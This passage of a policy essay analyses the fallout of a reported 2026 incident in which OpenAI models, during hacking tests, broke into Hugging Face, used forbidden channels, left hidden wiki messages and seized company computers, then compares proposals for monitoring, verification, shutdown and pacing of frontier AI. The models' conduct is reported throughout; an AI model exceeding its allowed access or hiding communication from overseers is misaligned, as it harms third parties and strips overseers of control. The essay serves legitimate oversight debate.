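There is also a reasonable argument that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. The test asked models to hack a practice target, not to escape from OpenAI's control, and some of the unauthorised communication began in training rather than in a test. A court would also have to decide whether using forbidden channels counts as deceiving the developer. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the intrusion was reportable. The same doubt applies in New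 York and Illinois.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported, but may not require the same for future incidents.

California's reporting gap matters most for less visible incidents. Officials could read about Hugging Face in the news within days, so a report to the state would have added little. The wiki messages stayed hidden for months, and a law requiring reports of near misses could have revealed them much earlier.

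### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not following its own safety framework.

The allegation rests on documents that anyone can compare. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for these models did not mention the tiers.

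OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the May document explained how its existing practices meet legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy contains no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident had made most prominent.

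In its answer, OpenAI showed that it had tested for some serious dangers but didn't explain the missing tiers. It may have assigned them without publishing them, and the Attorney General could check by asking for the internal ratings. If it did assign them, the dispute would depend on whether the framework promised publication. No official finding on the allegation is known. Even if a court found three violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would pay only $3 million.

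Compulsory disclosure still had one benefit in this case. Because OpenAI had to publish a framework, a small nonprofit with no access to the company could identify a possible violation within days of Astra's release.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the model that had driven most of the intrusion. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says the delay was costly.

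OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, software checked for signs of trouble in the written reasoning of many models in training and most coding agents used by staff, but it did not cover the hacking tests. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

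OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate in hindsight, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident. METR's October report on gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring covers the system as of 21 July, before most of these changes.

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for serious incidents and strengthen their security throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

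OpenAI wanted to define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not thousands of messages on a wiki that anyone could edit.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to ask California for more regulation. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), noted that large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors can. A self-interested proposal can still improve the law, but legislators should check whether the rules would burden small firms that pose little danger.

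### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

Officials first made requests that OpenAI could refuse. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs of the models' activity. OpenAI replied on 31 August without providing them, and Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. A week later, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that he was alarmed by the newly discovered websites and by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

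That last complaint concerned the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI had given both groups access, and on 26 August they published their own report on the models' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, they had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew at the time. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's account of why it missed the warnings in May. That account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but outsiders could not fully check it.

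Other officials could compel answers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI and served a subpoena at the start of October. He had unusual leverage over the company because he had signed a binding agreement that included security commitments when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that one commitment was an internal committee to review each model's safety.

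Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of making AI agents without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users. The suit came exactly four months after Hugging Face's announcement, which is fast for a legal response, although the case itself could take years.

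The Federal Trade Commission also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission had begun its inquiry during the summer, so the incidents may have widened an existing investigation.

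On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This is the clearest case of the incidents changing a politician's position. But a governor can't amend a statute by order, so SB 53's definition of an incident stayed the same, and agencies can impose new duties on developers only where existing law gives them the power.

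### Promises to the White House

By the end of September, President Trump's administration had agreed on "morally binding" safety commitments with OpenAI and other leading developers. The companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits, but the agreement has no legal force.

The industry did much of the drafting. Duball, citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early version of the commitments before the company leaders met the President. Zuckerberg called the result "a start". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the developers would have to make the commitments more specific and work out how to implement them.

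The details of the companies' promises will decide whether anyone can check them. A company could honour a general promise of independent audits by hiring a friendly auditor to review one minor product. It would find this much harder to do if the promise specified which systems to examine, who chooses the auditor and when the results must be published.

A developer could make the promises legally binding by adding them to its California safety framework, although SB 53 gives developers an incentive to promise little. Whether the companies add them would be a good test of how seriously they take the agreement.

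### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face incident, which makes the dismissals directly relevant to outside monitoring.

OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust that its work requires. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

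The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

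Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform an evaluator can still share something the company has a right to protect, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, especially because SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover those conversations. METR's work on OpenAI continued after the dismissals, and its report on the company's monitoring appeared later in October. But METR still depends on OpenAI's staff to explain what it sees.

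### What would have happened without publicity?

OpenAI would probably have made many of its security changes without public exposure. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July, two days before it told the public. The models had also taken control of a cluster of the company's own research computers, and it would have wanted to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also cites the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a reason for stronger safeguards. Publicity may have made the changes faster or more expensive, but nobody can measure by how much.

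There is a stronger case that public exposure affected disclosure and the official response. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki messages only after researchers had published them, and its reporting procedure followed within two weeks. Hugging Face's complaint could have led to an FBI investigation without any publicity. But California's reporting law had not required OpenAI to tell the state about the intrusion, and public statements, in place of an incident report, gave Bonta, Newsom and members of Congress grounds to act.

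OpenAI nevertheless already faced legal pressure when it admitted responsibility. Hugging Face had reported a crime, and OpenAI was bound by its agreement with Bonta. We can't infer from its quick admission that a developer with less to fear would be as open. Volkswagen also faced severe penalties but made excuses for 16 months, perhaps because it had cheated on purpose and had more to hide.

Publicity did not stop OpenAI from selling Astra, its most capable model. The company paused some internal work on the model while it improved security, but released it in early September, about six weeks after admitting the intrusion. By then, OpenAI had rated Astra as able to carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. Better safeguards may have justified the release, but OpenAI still made that decision itself.

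The exposure also depended on evidence outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face had its own security records, and the wiki kept a history of every edit. If a model causes trouble only inside its developer's systems, no outsider will have such records, and the public will learn of it only if the company or one of its employees discloses it.

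## What do the competing plans for AI add to monitoring?

The first warning came in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw models using forbidden channels. About seven weeks later, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The public did not learn of the earlier warning until August, and no American regulator had a clear power to halt the tests. Legislators, officials and AI companies have proposed several ways to fill these gaps, but by late November none of the main proposals was law. We can test each one by asking whether anyone outside OpenAI would have learned of the warning within those seven weeks, and whether they could have acted on it.

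### Transparency as a first step

The most modest plan is to make better use of the disclosure laws that states already have. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's SB 53 as a critical first step because it produces evidence that later laws can draw on. They think much of its success depends on choices officials still have to make, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in safety frameworks and how to sort incident reports. In an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey also defended mandated transparency as a starting point.

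Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained in June 2026 why his company had been wary of detailed rules in 2023 and 2024. It was clear then that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He argued that a law written at that time would probably have required the wrong things, and cited Collingridge's dilemma in support.

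This argument for waiting gets weaker as evidence arrives. A disclosure law is no longer needed to show that models can break into other companies' computers. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the state hears about enough serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

SB 53 would not have helped in May, because its definition of an incident left out most near misses. With a wider definition and the 15-day deadline, California could have received a report about a month before Hugging Face's announcement, if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing. The state could then have asked questions, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop the tests.

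### Near misses and test environments

Anna August, who audits AI systems, wants outsiders to see problems while a system is still in testing. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a university that hired her to check a chatbot. It was supposed to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar, but it had started opening students' personal records, though it did nothing further with them. The university's engineers fixed the fault and made no official record of it, because no rule required one and nobody had the job of tracking such events.

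EU law would not have required a report either. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, the duties for such systems don't apply until December 2027, and a near miss would not count as a serious incident anyway. The next organisation to install a similar chatbot therefore has no way to learn from this near miss.

August proposes requiring developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their test environments. None of these requirements would slow anyone down, which she considers an advantage because she thinks any company or country that stopped first would lose too much.

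Access to test environments is the most useful of the three, because OpenAI's trouble began in training and testing. An auditor who could read the logs might have found the forbidden messages in May. But a law limited to frontier developers would not cover the university, which only used an AI system.

A broad reporting duty could also produce more reports than anyone can read. August notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. But NASA handles a large volume of pilots' reports by sending alerts about only a small fraction. A similar body for AI would need enough staff to pick out the few reports that matter, and someone with the power to act on them.

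### Testing before release

Three recent plans would give outside testers a formal role. On 19 November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could set stricter rules. According to Kornbluh, the government would assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester, a weakness that the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors exposed. The sponsors are still writing the bill and asking for comments.

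Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), treats AI like nuclear material or dangerous germs. Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models. The framework doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release. It also proposes liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions.

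AI could change a lot in those six months, but Kelly's hazard levels might become outdated more slowly than a list of tests, because they would describe how much harm a model could do. Officials would still need new tests to decide a model's level.

California's plan goes further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises an expert report that followed within two months of Newsom's September order. The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom had recently signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. A check just before release would have come too late for OpenAI's problem, but checks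 during training might have caught it.

Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session or act under existing powers instead of waiting.

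A required test may still achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier federal proposal that would have required CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate each model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a developer would benefit whenever the centre was short of staff. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the FDA's oversight of drugs.

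Legislators could reverse the default and keep a model off the market until its tests are finished. Developers would then have a reason to support a larger testing budget, as drug companies did in 1992. But an underfunded agency could also delay safe and useful models.

### Regulatory markets

Private firms could do some of this work under government supervision. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets", which would work like this:

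1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators compete to develop methods of achieving it, and the government licenses those whose methods work.
3. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

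Private regulators could improve their methods without waiting for a new law, and they could pay enough to attract experts. Hadfield was also an adviser on Newsom's report.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in July 2026, comes close to this idea. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a new Commerce Department official would license verification organisations. Every developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. A developer that broke the rules could be liable for up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 has no daily fines.

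Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute, so that verifiers can change their methods as models improve. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* also argues for private verifiers over a government laboratory, because adequate tests don't exist yet and a market for verification would attract money and talent to invent them.

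Companies may hire the verifiers that are easiest to satisfy. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities while taking payment from the issuers. The bill orders the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry, but letting the government assign verifiers would be a stronger protection.

A market for verifiers also needs enough customers and measurable results. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and argues that a government assessor could be faster and more independent at that scale. Five customers can't support many competing verifiers, and losing one customer might ruin a verifier. The government could compare private regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it can't compare AI verifiers by counting the pandemics their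 clients caused, because careless and excellent verifiers would probably both have a count of zero.

The FRONTIER Act's safety standard could let developers skip worthwhile safeguards. A verifier would ask whether safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $500 billion and, with weak safeguards, its expected catastrophic harm is $100 billion. The model would pass, even if better safeguards costing $5 billion would cut the expected harm to $10 billion, a net gain to society of $85 billion. A better standard would require developers to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

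### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

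This could work within days, but only for extreme dangers. The bill defines catastrophic risk nearly as SB 53 does, as a risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its reporting duty is much broader. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report them, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

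OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' behaviour in May as a loss of control. Officials could then have known about it more than a month before the break-in. But forbidden messages between models would hardly have proved that a catastrophe was imminent, so officials would have needed a smaller power, such as the power to pause one test until OpenAI explained the messages.

Other proposals focus on the ability to shut a model down. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the biggest AI companies to be able to switch off their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The experts advising Newsom also want companies to prove that their shutdown procedures work.

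Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" leave unclear what evidence is enough. An unsure official may hesitate for weeks or act on a false alarm. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by naming some triggers in advance, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission. They would also need to let officials use their judgment, because the next dangerous event may not be on the list.

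The same article reports that an updated FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. This would strengthen monitoring if companies were fined for failing to report a near miss, but if they were fined for the near miss itself, engineers would have a reason to keep quiet, as pilots did when the FAA collected their reports. The update would also let states go beyond the federal rules. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53, which would have kept the governments that have moved fastest from strengthening their own laws.

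### Making development wait

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that people can't understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

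In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of development and on recursive self-improvement. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

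A simple calculation shows what the wait would do. Suppose that it takes *b* days to build a new generation of models, and that the developer must then wait *w* days before starting on the next. It can produce 365/(*b* + *w*) generations a year:

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
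| 10 days | 37 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if AI makes research very fast. This is an advantage over most fixed rules, which lose force as a technology speeds up. Even if a new generation of models took no time to build, the developer could produce only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

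The rule limits how often a company can take a step, but not how large each step can be. A company could also take many steps that each fall just short of "much stronger", so someone outside the company would have to decide which models count. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so 60 days leaves time for several rounds of tests, but it may not be enough time to develop a missing test or fix a serious fault.

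Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies to have access like an employee's. In May 2026, they would have been more useful than the wait, because they could have seen the messages when OpenAI's own staff did. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but a law would keep them in place even if a company wanted to remove them.

### Which plans could act within weeks?

| Plan | What it adds to monitoring | Who could stop a model | Timing |
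|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers' own reports | Nobody | 15 days for most incident reports |
| August | Registration and audits of test environments | Nobody | A fixed legal deadline for incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | Testers assigned by the government | The government, for serious and immediate danger | Bill still in preparation |
| Kelly | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified | Six months to set hazard levels, then continuous checks |
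| Newsom's experts | Independent checks at every stage | The state, in an emergency | Immediate orders once a law is in force |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers with access to records | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophe | 72 hours to report or refer, then an order |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies | The government, for risky training | Continuous access, plus a 60–90 day wait |

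Responding to a danger that develops within weeks requires someone independent already inside the company and an official who can act on what that person finds. California's plan comes closest because it combines checks during training with a power to order an immediate shutdown. The FRONTIER Act has a quicker and clearer emergency procedure, but only for very large disasters. Both plans would still need rules, staff and approved verifiers before they could work. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, which is very fast by American standards, but its summary mentions no default if they miss the deadline.

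### Capture, and the laws that already exist

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that a leading company will write rules that only leading companies can afford. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects, but he wants regulation and doesn't trust it to a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

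A waiting period could protect the leader, because nobody can overtake it if everyone waits equally long. But the largest developers would bear most of the burden of these plans. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI to hire a verifier. The suspicion of capture is a good reason for legislators to set the thresholds and for the government to choose the testers, but it is not a reason to reject inside evaluators, who would subject Anthropic to the same scrutiny as its rivals.

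Consumer protection and negligence law can punish a company for poor safeguards, but it doesn't place an inspector in the company's test environment. This weakens another objection, that existing law is enough. Officials have already used existing law against OpenAI, through California's lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas, but only after the break-in. California also had unusual leverage from its agreement with OpenAI, which other developers never signed.

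### China and the incident hotline

A slowdown in one country could let another catch up. If American developers were six months ahead and waited 75 days per generation while Chinese developers didn't wait at all, the lead would run out during the third wait. Reporting and testing take much less time, so this objection applies mainly to waits and pauses.

Amodei proposes negotiating with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead during a slowdown, but they may also make China less willing to agree to one. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, so a joint limit looks unlikely for now.

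The two governments have made some progress on AI incidents. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting them, which Amodei welcomed. One precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI hotline could keep one country from mistaking a runaway model's cyberattack for a deliberate attack by the other.

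A hotline is fast, but it carries only what each government knows and chooses to share. Nuclear monitors can detect an explosion on another continent, but an AI model that escapes its test environment may leave no trace abroad. In May 2026, American officials could not have warned China about OpenAI's models because OpenAI had not told them. A hotline therefore needs a domestic law that requires developers to report early.

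### The case for a longer halt

Some people think none of these plans would allow enough time. August cites a July declaration in which the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel Prize winners called for a global slowdown. Kornbluh reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement. She also cites OpenAI board member Paul Christiano's warning of "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over within six to 12 months.

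The case for a halt is that some failures would be irreversible and nobody yet knows how to rule them out. If the Washington Examiner article is right that experts can't say when they have tested a model enough, a model could pass every available test and still be dangerous. A 90-day wait ends whether or not researchers have solved the problem, but a halt could last until developers met a stated condition, such as having a reliable method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers. The pause on some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s similarly gave scientists time to agree on safeguards.

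Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits, including new medical treatments. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible", since rivals such as Elon Musk would never agree. Musk has since responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, as Karpf notes, which weakens that example, although praising a proposal is much easier than stopping work.

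Developers must also be able to meet the condition for ending a halt. If it required proof that a model could never cause a disaster, the halt would never end, and governments would face growing pressure to abandon it. A narrower halt on using AI to design stronger AI would leave existing products on sale, so the public would lose less. But it would be harder to verify, because the banned research might use the same computers and coding tools as permitted work.

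A halt would need more monitoring than any other plan, because a company or country that cheated could gain a decisive lead. Inspectors would have to know where the large computing centres are and what they are used for. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's research institute wanted to help build the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require. Governments can start building these systems without deciding whether to halt, but if they wait until a dangerous model appears, the systems probably won't be ready in time.
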